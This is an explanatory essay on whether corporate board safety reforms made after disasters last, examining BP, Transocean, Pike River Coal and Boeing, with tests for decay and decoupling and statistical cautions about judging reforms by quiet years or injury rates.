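# Whether board safety reforms made after disasters last, and what they imply for AI developers

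## How boards oversee safety and what usually changes after a disaster

Board safety reforms change how a company's directors oversee the risk of serious accidents, and companies mostly make them after a disaster. They set up a committee of directors to monitor safety, bring engineers or scientists onto the board, appoint a senior safety executive, and accept an outsider who checks for some years whether they make the promised changes. Oil companies, aircraft makers and nuclear operators have all made such reforms, BP more than once. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are now setting up safety oversight, so it matters to them whether the older reforms lasted.

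### What directors do and what they leave to managers

Shareholders elect directors to oversee a company on their behalf. Together, the directors form the board, which chooses the chief executive, approves strategy and large spending, sets senior pay and monitors results. In *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes a standard definition of governance as what the board does and how it sets the company's values, as distinct from daily management by full-time executives. Some directors are also executives. An independent director is not an executive and has no other material tie to the company, such as a large contract with it.

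The division can be very sharp. At the oil company BP in the mid-2000s, the board delegated management to the group chief executive and then checked that he stayed within certain written limits. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, list two limits that concerned safety. One obliged him to consider what health, safety and environmental consequences would do to long-term shareholder value. The other forbade unsafe treatment of people working for BP. (The panel, under the former US Secretary of State James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries after an explosion at the one in Texas City in 2005.)

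A full board has little time for any one subject, so it delegates subjects to committees, small groups of directors who study them and report back. A board safety committee oversees safety. The board sets out the committee's membership, subjects and powers in a charter, which defines its mandate, meaning what it may examine, demand and publish. The charter's wording matters because a committee that may only "review" what management sends it has much less power than one that may summon staff, hire its own engineers or order an inspection.

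In Corporate Board Member's *What Boards Should Learn From Deepwater Horizon*, a former chief executive of the Californian oil company Aera Energy advises boards without a safety committee to assign safety oversight to an existing committee, most likely the one for governance and nominations. He says its members should regularly ask managers about trends, what worries them, and what happens to people when an audit raises concerns.

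### How safety information reaches the board

Directors learn about a refinery or a laboratory mainly from reports, which managers condense at each level on the way up. Baker and colleagues traced this process at BP. Each refinery manager wrote an annual safety report to the head of refining. Refining staff merged these into a single worldwide report for the chief executive of the Refining and Marketing division, leaving out the figures for individual refineries. The division merged its information again for the group chief executive, and a company-wide summary then went to the Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee, the directors who monitored safety.

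The committee's report for 2005 tracked six measures: deaths, two injury rates, uncontrolled releases, greenhouse gas emissions, and fines. In the report for 2002, BP's central safety staff had promised to also track two better signs of danger: overdue equipment inspections and leaks of oil or gas from pipes and vessels. None of the later reports to the committee covered BP's performance on either. At Texas City, the number of leaks per year rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

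The directors did hear some bad news. The report on 2001 described a failure of process equipment as a continuing high risk, and the report on 2004 recorded no material improvement in a "widespread tolerance" of broken safety rules. It is harder to establish how much they missed. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that managers had left three major accidents at Texas City out of safety reports to group executives and directors. But a committee report passage reproduced by Baker and colleagues mentions a fire at the refinery in early 2004, so the omission may not have been complete. The panel also left open whether top executives lacked data on individual refineries or had it and failed to respond. It never met BP's directors and worked from the committee's reports, parts of its minutes, a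 briefing by the corporate secretary and interviews with managers, so its account of the boardroom is thinner than its account of the refineries.

### The three lines model

Many companies sort the people who deal with risk into three groups, which auditors call the three lines model. The first line is operating staff and their managers, who create risk by running the plant and have to control it day to day. The second is risk and compliance staff, who write standards, give expert advice and check on operations, but answer to management. The third is internal audit, which runs no operations, tests whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, and reports to both the board and the chief executive. This is meant to give directors at least one source of information that does not pass through the managers being examined.

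BP had people in all three roles, but according to Baker and colleagues, little of what its safety audits found reached top executives. Every three years, teams made up almost entirely of BP employees from other sites audited each refinery's precautions against major accidents, usually in a single week. They presented their findings to the refinery's own managers, who decided what to do and when to count a problem as solved. The head of Refining and Marketing was apparently told either that a site complied or that certain things needed attention, and sometimes received a summary of audit findings a few times a year or discussed audits with the internal audit group.

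The internal auditors in London did better. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company in March 2004 and found leadership and accountability problems in 28 business units, along with risk assessments that were often incomplete. The head of Refining and Marketing then told his managers to review vehicle safety and the control of hazardous work such as lifting and working at heights. Internal audit had found much of what was wrong, but management made poor choices about what to fix.

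### Process safety and injury rates

That choice makes more sense given that BP's managers were treating two different problems as one. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions, fires and toxic releases, while personal safety concerns everyday injuries from falls, cuts and vehicle crashes. Companies usually measure personal safety with an injury rate, the number of recorded injuries for a given number of hours worked. Explosions are so rare that they barely affect this rate in a normal year. A company can therefore improve its injury rate for years by reducing falls and crashes while its pipes corrode and its alarms go untested.

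Texas City is the standard example. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the visiting head of Refining and Marketing that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". That year the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the national table for mechanical availability, the share of time equipment is fit to run. Managers completed 95 percent of their process safety tasks in 2002 but only 79 percent in 2004. On March 17, 2005, the head of the site told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. Six days later, operators restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead had been in or near office trailers close to the stack.

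Twenty-three workers died at BP's Texas City refinery in the thirty years before the explosion, three of them in 2004. But the injury rate was low and falling, and BP's safety vice president for refining told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening but held back for that reason. Baker and colleagues note that US law required companies to record only injuries, and they doubted that other refiners were much better.

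Safety engineers use two other kinds of measure. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as leaks. Leading indicators show whether safeguards are in order before anything fails, such as the share of inspections that are overdue. Neither kind guarantees safety, since a vessel can burst the day after it passes inspection. Both also depend on honest reporting, so a board that asks for better indicators still needs some reason to believe the numbers. Learning from near misses, which are events that could have caused a disaster but did not, depends on honest reporting too. In the panel's survey at Texas City, 56 percent of maintenance workers agreed that people generally don't bother to report minor process incidents and near misses.

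### The usual package of reforms

After a disaster, investigators, regulators and companies tend to choose some combination of the same six remedies. The aftermath of Texas City illustrates most of them.

- A board safety committee, or a stronger charter for the one that exists.
- New directors who understand the technology. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to add a director with expertise in process safety.
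- A chief safety officer, meaning a senior executive with staff of their own and direct access to the chief executive and the board. Baker and colleagues found that BP had no high-ranking leader for process safety dedicated to its refining business.
- A monitor: an outside person or body who checks, for a set period, whether the company carries out its promises. The panel asked BP's board to engage one for at least five years, to receive a report from the monitor every year, and to publish an account of progress. BP said it would adopt the panel's recommendations, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's US Refineries*.
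- Pay tied to safety. Texas City had done this and then stopped: the refinery's process safety manager observed that staff completed fewer safety tasks after the measure dropped out of the bonus formula in 2003.
- A regulator's order. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, fined BP $21 million for 301 violations, and the settlement obliged the company to hire a process safety expert to audit the refinery.

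These remedies differ in who can undo them. A company can let a committee become inactive, replace a director, move a safety officer down the hierarchy or rewrite a bonus formula without outside approval. A monitor serves only for a fixed term. Only a regulator's order carries a legal penalty, and only while the regulator keeps checking compliance.

They also differ in how directly they affect what managers care about. Carolyn Merritt, who had chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board during its investigation, argued in Oil & Gas Journal's *Corporate culture key to safety performance* (2007) that a company's culture shows in what it rewards with bonuses and promotions. On that view, a new committee changes little if a plant manager still gets ahead by cutting costs. BP's history gives her some support, because a board committee had been reading safety reports for years before the explosion.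 The committee was not enough to prevent it, although nobody can say how the refinery would have fared without one.

The general evidence for the package is weaker than its popularity might suggest. The Health and Safety Executive reviewed ten major accidents and failures and concluded that poor governance probably contributes to many disasters. It could not show that good governance leads to good safety, because it looked only at organisations where something had gone badly wrong and had no comparison with companies that ran their boards in much the same way but had no accident.

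### Five disasters and what followed them

Much of what can be learned about the durability of these reforms comes from five cases.

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, causing no immediate deaths. In response, US nuclear utilities jointly founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sends teams to inspect and rate its members' plants.

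The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. It led to the Baker panel, to an outside monitor reporting to BP's board, and to new process safety measures for senior executives.

In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. BP then created a central division for safety and operational risk. Its later plea agreement with the US government added outside monitors for process safety and for ethics.

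In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. TEPCO later set up a Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee of outside experts to advise its board.

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, according to the Health and Safety Executive. Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and the company later appointed a chief aerospace safety officer.

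After Three Mile Island a whole industry changed its arrangements, but in most of the other cases a single company made the reforms under pressure from governments. BP appears twice, and it had an earlier warning too. In 2000, three serious but non-fatal incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland led it to write a company-wide process safety standard. Baker and colleagues believed that BP then turned to other concerns as time passed and outside scrutiny faded. They feared the same would happen to their own recommendations, and warned BP not to let them slip when refining profits fell, managers changed or the company merged with another. The Deepwater Horizon blowout came a little over three years after their report. To judge whether the reforms lasted, at BP or elsewhere, one would need to know which parts were still working years later, when the people who had asked for them were no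 longer watching.

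## What it means for a safety reform to last

Years after a disaster, a board safety committee can still have its name, charter and members but not have met for a year, or it can meet every quarter without ever changing a decision. Anyone who claims that a reform has lasted therefore has to say which of its features lasted, and four tests help to identify them.

- Form: the body still exists. It has members, a charter and a place on the organisation chart, and the company's annual report usually shows this.
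- Activity: the body does its work. Its members meet, visit sites, ask for data, and go back to check whether managers fixed what they promised to fix. The evidence is in minutes and inspection records, which outsiders seldom see.
- Authority: the body can change or stop something, and has done so. A charter may grant the power, but a postponed start-up, or a repair that managers had wanted to put off, is better evidence.
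- Effect: the risk of a disaster is lower than it would have been without the reform.

A reform can pass one test and fail another. A committee may work hard but have no power, or it may have power but focus on the wrong hazard, as BP's head of refining did after the 2004 internal audit review.

### Decay, decoupling, expiry and absorption

A committee has decayed if it keeps its form but now fails a test of activity, authority or effect that it once passed. Sociologists use a different term for committees that never passed.

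*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt many offices and programmes because outsiders expect to see them, whether or not they help with the work. They give the organisation legitimacy, which helps it get money and survive. But the outside rules are general, daily work is full of exceptions, and following the rules closely can be expensive. So the organisation keeps the formal structure and loosens its connection to what people do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers then leave tasks to professionals without looking closely, goals stay vague, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Data on results also tend to disappear. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which they say try to ignore information on cure rates.

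This can happen without anyone lying. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith, and checking their work would seem insulting. Meyer and Rowan thought this confidence was sincere and sometimes useful, because people who believe in the structure work hard to make things turn out well.

Their article proposes a theory for others to test, built largely on examples such as schools and hospitals, but it fits disaster prevention rather well. They expected decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge an organisation's output, and nobody can observe a prevented accident. A company that sets up a committee just after a disaster, while investors and politicians want to see action, has a strong reason to get the form right and a weaker one to give the committee power, so some of these committees may be decoupled from the start.

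A reform can also end without failing. A monitor with a five-year term leaves after five years, as planned. A company may close a special committee because ordinary managers and directors now routinely do its work.

| Pattern | The formal body | The work |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Still exists | Real at first, later weak or absent |
| Decoupling at birth | Still exists | Never real |
| Planned expiry | Ends on the agreed date | Real until then |
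| Absorption into routine | Gone, or merged into another body | Continues elsewhere with the same force |

Telling these patterns apart requires evidence from at least two dates. Someone who observes an idle committee only once cannot tell whether it decayed or was decoupled from the start, and the remedies differ. If the committee once worked, it makes sense to ask what weakened it, but if it never did, its original design or motive was probably at fault. Absorption is the easiest pattern to claim falsely, because a company can say that everybody is now responsible for the work when nobody is. A company that claims absorption should be able to name the people who took over the work and show that they have the old committee's powers.

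### Pike River Coal

On November 19, 2010, an explosion killed 29 men in Pike River Coal's underground mine on the West Coast of New Zealand. The company was a new business that had written a board safety committee into its governance manual. The committee was not a response to an earlier disaster, so the case provides little evidence about whether reforms made after disasters last. But it is a good test of the definitions, because the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, which reported in 2012, questioned the chairman at length about what the committee did.

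The committee easily passed the test of form. Its members were the board chairman, John Dow, and another director, Raymond Meyer. According to the commission's chapter on *Organisational structure*, Dow had made his career in metal mining, Meyer was a mechanical engineer, and apparently none of the directors had worked in underground coal mining. Under its broad charter, the committee had to assess how well managers led on safety, receive reports of significant incidents, review risks and monitor compliance with the law. Two months before the explosion, the company described both the committee and its own "strong safety culture" in a filing with the New Zealand stock exchange.

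The committee did not stay active. Its charter called for two meetings a year, but the most recent had taken place 13 months before the explosion, unless one counts a full board meeting on November 15 at which directors questioned the mine's general manager about safety. The 2011 calendar listed board meetings but no committee meetings.

The committee also exercised little authority over management. It recommended that outsiders audit the safety systems, but gave way when senior managers wanted to wait until the systems were established. Dow told the commission that governance and management were as separate as church and state. He did not think the committee needed information from anyone but the health and safety manager, and said other managers could raise concerns with him at company dinners or barbecues, for example.

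Dow explained the missed meetings by saying that the board as a whole had begun to take more interest in health and safety. This amounts to a claim that the full board had absorbed the work of those meetings, and the Royal Commission found evidence that helps to check it. The board did meet monthly, and part of each operations report dealt with safety, but the statistics were mainly injury rates and time lost through accidents. The directors appear to have received nothing showing that gas monitoring and ventilation worked.

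They also missed written warnings. Hawcroft Consulting, which surveyed the mine for its insurers in 2010, rated a methane explosion as "possible" and repeated its 2009 call for a risk assessment of the whole operation. Dow had not read the report and the board never discussed it. A consultant, David Stewart, visited eight times that year to check whether the mine complied with the law. He found, among other things, no remote gas monitoring connected to the control room. Dow talked with Stewart before the audit and asked him afterwards how it had gone, but did not ask for the reports.

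Six times over five days in October, methane rose above 5 percent of the air, about the concentration at which it can explode. Dow considered these incidents a matter for the mine's managers and expected the board to hear of them at its next meeting. At the meeting on November 15, the mine manager told directors that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem, according to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*. The board was doing little of the committee's job, even if it had taken on that responsibility.

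Pike River fits more than one category. The committee had met at some point before the 13-month gap, so its activity decayed. But the commission's account contains no instance of the committee making managers do something they did not want to do, which looks more like decoupling from the start. Company policy also required an overall risk management committee, which the company never created, so that reform did not exist even in form.

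The explosion does not show whether two more meetings a year would have made a difference. They might have changed nothing if directors had reviewed the same injury figures and deferred to managers as much as before.

### Why a quiet decade proves little

Suppose that a company has one disaster every 20 years on average, and that disasters occur independently of one another at a steady rate. The number of disasters in a given period then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If the rate is λ per year, the probability of no disasters in t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. For ten years:

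- at the old rate of one in 20 years, the probability of no disaster is e^(−10/20), or about 0.61;
- if a reform halves the rate to one in 40 years, it is e^(−10/40), or about 0.78.

A decade without a disaster is the most likely outcome whether the reform halved the risk or did nothing. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after such a decade, raise the probability that the reform worked from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

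Statisticians usually reject the old rate if the observed result would have had a probability below 5 percent under it. For a rate of one disaster every 20 years, that takes about 60 quiet years, since e^(−60/20) is just under 0.05. Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is greater than 30, the highest plausible risk per case is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who report operations without complications. Sixty quiet years give 3/60 per year, or one disaster every 20 years. Ten quiet years, counted as 120 months, give 3/120 per month, or roughly one disaster every three years. Ten quiet years alone therefore cannot rule out a sixfold rise in risk since the reform.

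Waiting longer would not help much either. If a reform halved the rate of disasters, the chance of 60 years in a row without one would be only about 22 percent, so most reforms this effective would fail a 60-year test.

The model is simpler than any real company, where equipment ages and people grow less attentive. Pooling data across companies gathers years of experience faster, since 60 plants produce 60 plant-years in a single year. But that only works if the plants are similar and an accident at one does not change how the others operate.

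When the count is zero, the conclusion also depends heavily on prior beliefs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends openly using all the available information, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. At a refinery or a mine, that information includes the condition of the pipes, alarms and gas detectors.

### Substitute measures and how they mislead

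The most common substitute is the injury rate. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies for *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020). They attributed 96 to 98 percent of the variation in recordable injury rates to chance and found no association between those rates and deaths. They advise companies not to use the rate to judge whether a safety reform worked.

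Small numbers explain much of the problem. Take a company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours, which is about a year's work for 100 people. Its result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries the next year, the rate has doubled and the company has learned almost nothing. (The paper puts its total data at 3.26 trillion hours, which would mean roughly 100 million full-time workers at ten companies. That is hard to believe, but the point about small numbers does not depend on it.)

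Overdue repairs to safety equipment are a more relevant measure, because each one is a known weakness in the defences against a disaster. But managers can shrink the backlog without doing the repairs, by extending deadlines or inspecting less. A raw total also counts a worn handrail the same as a broken gas detector.

The share of audit findings marked closed means little when managers decide for themselves what counts as closed, as they did at BP's refineries. Whether the same finding comes back is usually more revealing. Hawcroft made the same recommendation to Pike River two years running, which showed that the company had not resolved the problem.

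A rise in reported near misses may mean that the plant has become more dangerous or that staff have become more candid. A low count can also mislead, because some events may never be reported to the board. At Pike River, records from the mine described many dangerous events that nobody reported to the board, so directors who counted only the reports they received would have been falsely reassured. Directors would probably learn more by following a few individual reports from the workface to the boardroom, and noting where each one stops, than by looking at the total.

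The most direct evidence that a committee has authority is a record of reversing managers' decisions, such as delaying a start-up against the plant manager's wishes. A committee with no reversals is harder to judge. It may lack power, or managers may never propose risky plans because they know it will refuse them. Drafts can help distinguish the two if they show that managers changed a plan because they expected the committee to object. Reversals can also mislead, because a committee that wants to look strong can overturn decisions nobody cares about.

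Any one of these measures is easy to improve without improving safety. It is harder to fake several together, such as a backlog that shrinks while the number of inspections holds steady and old findings stop recurring.

### Which failures get investigated

Most of what outsiders know about idle committees comes from inquiries into disasters. The Health and Safety Executive studied disasters partly because good safety performance is hard to identify. It warned that the faults it found are probably not confined to firms that have major accidents, which receive independent scrutiny that most other firms avoid.

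Judging reforms by their published failures gives a distorted picture of how well they last. Suppose 100 companies reform after a disaster. At half of them the reform holds, and each company averages one disaster every 40 years. At the other half it decays, and the average returns to one every 20 years. Over the next ten years, about 11 of the 50 companies with working reforms have another disaster, as do about 20 of the 50 with decayed ones. Investigators examine these 31 companies and find decay at 20, or nearly two-thirds, although the true share among all 100 is half. The other 30 companies with decayed reforms have no disaster that decade, and people may well cite them as successes.

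Now suppose that decay makes no difference and all 100 companies have the old disaster rate. Investigators would still find decayed reforms at the companies involved in half of the new disasters, and they would be strongly tempted to name the decay as a cause. To test this, they would have to check how many committees had also stopped meeting at companies that had no disaster.

Pike River shows how much outsiders can depend on an inquiry to learn whether a board's safety committee is working. Before the explosion, investors could read in a stock exchange filing that the board had a safety committee with experienced members. The committee had gone 13 months without meeting, which became known because a royal commission questioned the chairman and examined the company's papers. The commission's account still had gaps because the chief executive who had resigned in September 2010 had moved to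 Australia and refused to give evidence.

To count more fairly how often board safety committees decayed, researchers would select companies by the date of their reform, before looking at what happened next. They would rely on records that regulators and monitors keep whether or not another disaster occurs. Many companies without a second disaster publish no committee minutes, so their outcomes should often be recorded as "unknown".

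## How often board safety committees decayed

BP, Transocean, Boeing and Pike River Coal each had a board safety committee when they suffered a serious accident. Only Pike River's, which had not met for 13 months, had clearly decayed. Transocean's met once in the year of its accident. BP's was receiving safety data every quarter, and Boeing's had a formal role in judging executives' performance. BP and Boeing are the only two of the four known to have made their reforms after an earlier disaster. As far as outsiders can tell, their committees were still working, but the changes they were meant to oversee had not fully reached the people who drilled the well or built the aircraft.

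### BP from Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

After the Texas City explosion, BP gave its board's safety committee more information and a wider role. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists four changes. BP hired an outside expert, Duane Wilson, to advise the board on process safety for a fixed five-year term. It created a Group Operational Risk Committee at the top of the company. It gave the directors' committee, by then called the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, a wider role in assessing health and safety risks. After hiring Wilson, it began to compile the Orange Book, a set of safety indicators that the committee received in quarterly reports.

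The Orange Book was meant to fill a known gap by giving the committee leading as well as lagging indicators. Its quarterly data also meets part of a later standard from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. *CSB Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives* advises offshore oil companies to hold quarterly reviews of process safety, monthly briefings at board meetings and regular site visits, and to name one director to lead on process safety. BP's committee passes the test of form and probably the test of activity, although a quarterly report shows only that the directors received data, and they may have done little with it.

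The indicators in the Orange Book were limited, and the directors were badly placed to notice. In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had asked BP to appoint to the committee a non-executive director with professional experience of refining and process safety. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, BP still had no independent director with that experience, and no independent member of the committee had a professional background in offshore drilling. The CSB argued that members without such experience could end up relying entirely on a BP employee to tell them what the data left out. It considered it fair to ask whether a better qualified director would have made a difference, but did not claim to know the answer.

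The committee's authority is harder to judge. The Chemical Safety Board's history of BP's governance gives no example of the committee making managers delay or change anything in the five years between the two accidents, though such cases may have occurred.

Judged by their effect, BP's safety reforms did badly at Macondo, a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig, the Deepwater Horizon, belonged to the drilling contractor Transocean. Since Texas City, BP had been introducing an operating management system, a common set of rules for running its sites safely. In BP's annual report for 2009, the chief executive, Tony Hayward, told shareholders that all the refineries and petrochemical plants BP operated now used the system, as did 47 of its 54 exploration and production sites. He expected the rest to follow in 2010.

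The Macondo well gained little from BP's reforms after Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP had built a robust risk management system, but that its introduction lagged behind the planning and drilling of the well. The system also required BP to extend its rules to hired rigs, through contracts and through documents linking its safety rules to the contractor's, but BP did not do so. In May 2008, a presentation to BP's drilling leaders proposed that the company and its contractors agree in detail who was responsible for each barrier against a major accident. BP dropped the idea, and two years later its staff and Transocean's crew were working on the Macondo well without such an agreement.

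Managers' incentives had not changed much either. Their individual performance agreements mainly rewarded results such as drilling speed and finished wells. Safety counted for less and was measured mostly by injury rates. If directors did not understand why these incentives were dangerous in drilling, they had no reason to challenge them.

Outsiders could have seen very little of this. BP's 2009 annual report listed three safety indicators, which were recordable injuries, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. The injury rate had fallen to 0.34, from 0.43 the year before. Hayward also reported that major incidents in refining and marketing were down 90 percent since 2005. BP did not publish the incident counts, so shareholders could not tell whether incidents had fallen from fifty to five or from ten to one.

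Even at Texas City, BP was slow to finish the repairs. In September 2009, four years after the explosion, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration warned that BP had still not worked out which alarms in each unit were critical to process safety. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty, the largest in the agency's history, for failing to correct hazards. Because these violations had not caused the explosion, they are evidence of slow repair more than of a relapse.

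The date of the blowout is some evidence that BP's reforms had failed, but the details of what BP failed to do at Macondo are much better evidence. The Poisson model used earlier for quiet decades also applies to a quick second disaster. If a company averages one disaster every 20 years and a reform does nothing, the probability of at least one disaster in the next 3.3 years is 1 − e^(−3.3/20), or about 15 percent. If the reform halves the rate, the probability is 1 − e^(−3.3/40), or about 8 percent. A disaster that soon is therefore about twice as likely if the reform did nothing. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability that the reform worked from 50 percent to about 34 percent.

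The Baker panel had feared that BP's attention would fade as it had after Grangemouth. The history of BP's operating management system points to another problem, an unfinished rollout. When the well blew out, BP had introduced the system at its refineries, where the last disaster had happened, but not yet at all of its oilfields. Decay may also have played a part, but not at sites the system had not reached.

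*Safety Board Finds Oil Industry Failing to Learn From Past Disasters* (Schor 2010) reports that the Chemical Safety Board's lead investigator, Don Holmstrom, asked at a hearing in December 2010 whether the same failures of risk management lay behind both accidents. Four months later BP's chairman, Carl-Henric Svanberg, told shareholders that the full board would keep a close watch on safety, according to Dittrick of the Oil & Gas Journal. BP's annual reports for 2011 to 2014 described safety in much more detail, including how the company managed its contractors. Its 2017 annual report still listed the safety committee, with at least one independent director as a member, and noted that Svanberg attended its meetings. The committee therefore passed the test of form seven years after the blowout, but this is little evidence about whether it passed the other three.

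### Transocean

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed much of its crew. According to its annual reports, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board studied, the board's Health, Safety and Environment Committee met once in 2010, the year the rig sank and 11 workers died. That year the audit committee met 17 times, the executive compensation committee five times, and the committees for corporate governance and for finance and benefits four times each.

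The annual report for 2010 carried accounts from the audit and compensation committees. It had none from the safety committee.

The safety committee also did not control what Transocean counted as safe. The executive compensation committee set the targets for the bonus plan, which weighted financial results at 70 percent, new rigs at 10 percent and safety at 20 percent. The safety part combined the recordable injury rate, a company measure of how severe incidents could have been, and a count of dangerous dropped objects. None of these measured process safety. In 2009, Transocean reported its best injury rate ever, 0.77 per 200,000 hours, although four of its employees died in accidents on its rigs that year. After the disaster, it awarded bonuses for 2010, which it called the best year for safety in its history, and the backlash led the chief executive to apologise.

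One meeting in 2010, the year of the blowout, is weak activity, but a single year's figure cannot show decay because it does not show whether the committee had once done more. The committee may have been decoupled from the start, or the full board may have taken over the subject after the disaster. If the board did take over, the directors did not make that visible, since the next annual report summarised the company's own investigation of the blowout without mentioning any lapse by Transocean.

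Things had improved by 2014, when safety made up 30 percent of Transocean's bonus calculation. The company measured safety by fires, explosions, uncontrolled releases and other events that could have caused a major accident. The improvement had taken about four years, and the reform that outsiders could see was in the pay formula.

### Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee

After the two 737 MAX crashes, a temporary committee set up by Boeing's board examined how the company designed and developed aircraft from April to August 2019. Under its recommendations, which the board adopted, all of Boeing's engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. A new product safety organisation would report to both the chief engineer and a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee of directors, giving the directors a source of information that does not depend entirely on the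 chief executive.

The permanent committee's mandate covers design, manufacture, operation, maintenance and delivery. The board also made safety experience one of the criteria for choosing new directors, separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and required its compensation committee to consult the safety committee on executives' safety performance. In 2020 it allowed the company to take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision had compromised safety. In 2021 the company added a chief aerospace safety officer, who reported to the chief engineer.

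Boeing had promised one of the reforms, a safety management system, before the crashes. Such a system is a set of routines for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. In 2009 Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that it expected to benefit little from one. In 2015 it promised to introduce one as part of a settlement with the FAA over production problems. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes the system as the centrepiece of the changes Boeing announced in September 2019, when the system was still under development. The FAA accepted it for the commercial aircraft business in 2020, after the two crashes.

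In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring an expert panel to review safety management at Boeing. The panel's 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, universities and manufacturers, including Boeing. From March 2023 to February 2024, they read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews. Their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

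The panel saw much more of the workforce than of the board. It interviewed one director, and its observations on the board rest mainly on the proxy statement for 2023, the document a listed US company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. It did not report how often the Aerospace Safety Committee met, or whether the committee had ever overruled a manager. The panel named the committee in only one of its 53 recommendations, where it asked Boeing to tell the committee what people outside the company say about safety. But the panel had signed confidentiality agreements and could not publish proprietary material, so these omissions do not prove that the committee was passive.

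The clearest evidence about the board concerns pay. In 2022, operational performance made up 15 percent of the formula for executives' annual bonuses, and product safety made up a third of that, or 5 points. The company score was 116 percent of target, so product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the award (5 ÷ 116). Executives also had to complete training in the safety management system to receive long-term awards. Before Deepwater Horizon, Transocean had given safety four times as much weight, but based it mostly on injuries. A small weight on the right hazard might do more good than a large weight on the wrong one, but neither example shows that the weighting changed how executives behaved.

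The panel was more critical of what it found below board level. It asked Boeing for evidence of a commitment to safety above all other priorities, and judged that the documents, surveys and interviews did not objectively show a commitment that matched Boeing's own descriptions. It saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Many employees could not explain what the safety management system was for. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

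Some of this looks like decoupling. More than 1,000 people at Boeing approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. To protect them from pressure, Boeing assigned them new supervisors instead of the managers whose work they judge. According to the FAA's expert panel, this reduced opportunities for retaliation, although managers could still influence pay and furlough rankings. But some engineers told the panel that, despite the change "on paper", they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures also still described the old structure.

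A more charitable reading is that the panel reviewed Boeing in the middle of a reorganisation. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) describes that reorganisation as completed in 2023. The panel, which finished its work in February 2024, called it "not yet fully implemented". Both descriptions may be accurate, because a new organisation chart can be complete some time before people follow it.

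How concerns travel upwards matters more for the Aerospace Safety Committee, because directors can't learn from a warning that an engineer's supervisor never passes on. Boeing had set up a confidential reporting channel, Speak Up, in 2019, but employees told the panel that they doubted its anonymity and preferred to go to their own managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded these concerns and resolved them systematically. In some cases, a manager might have to investigate a complaint from within their own chain of command.

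In 2023 Boeing created boards within its programmes and departments to track safety risks. Boeing says these boards can pass a risk to the chief executive and the Aerospace Safety Committee "if appropriate". This route is sensible, but how well it works depends on who decides what is appropriate and how many risks the boards have passed on.

On January 5, 2024, as the expert panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, Michael Delaney, called the accident a stark reminder of the link between the quality of the company's work and the safety of its aircraft. The expert panel was not asked to investigate particular accidents, but it wrote that quality problems that became public during its review had added to its concerns.

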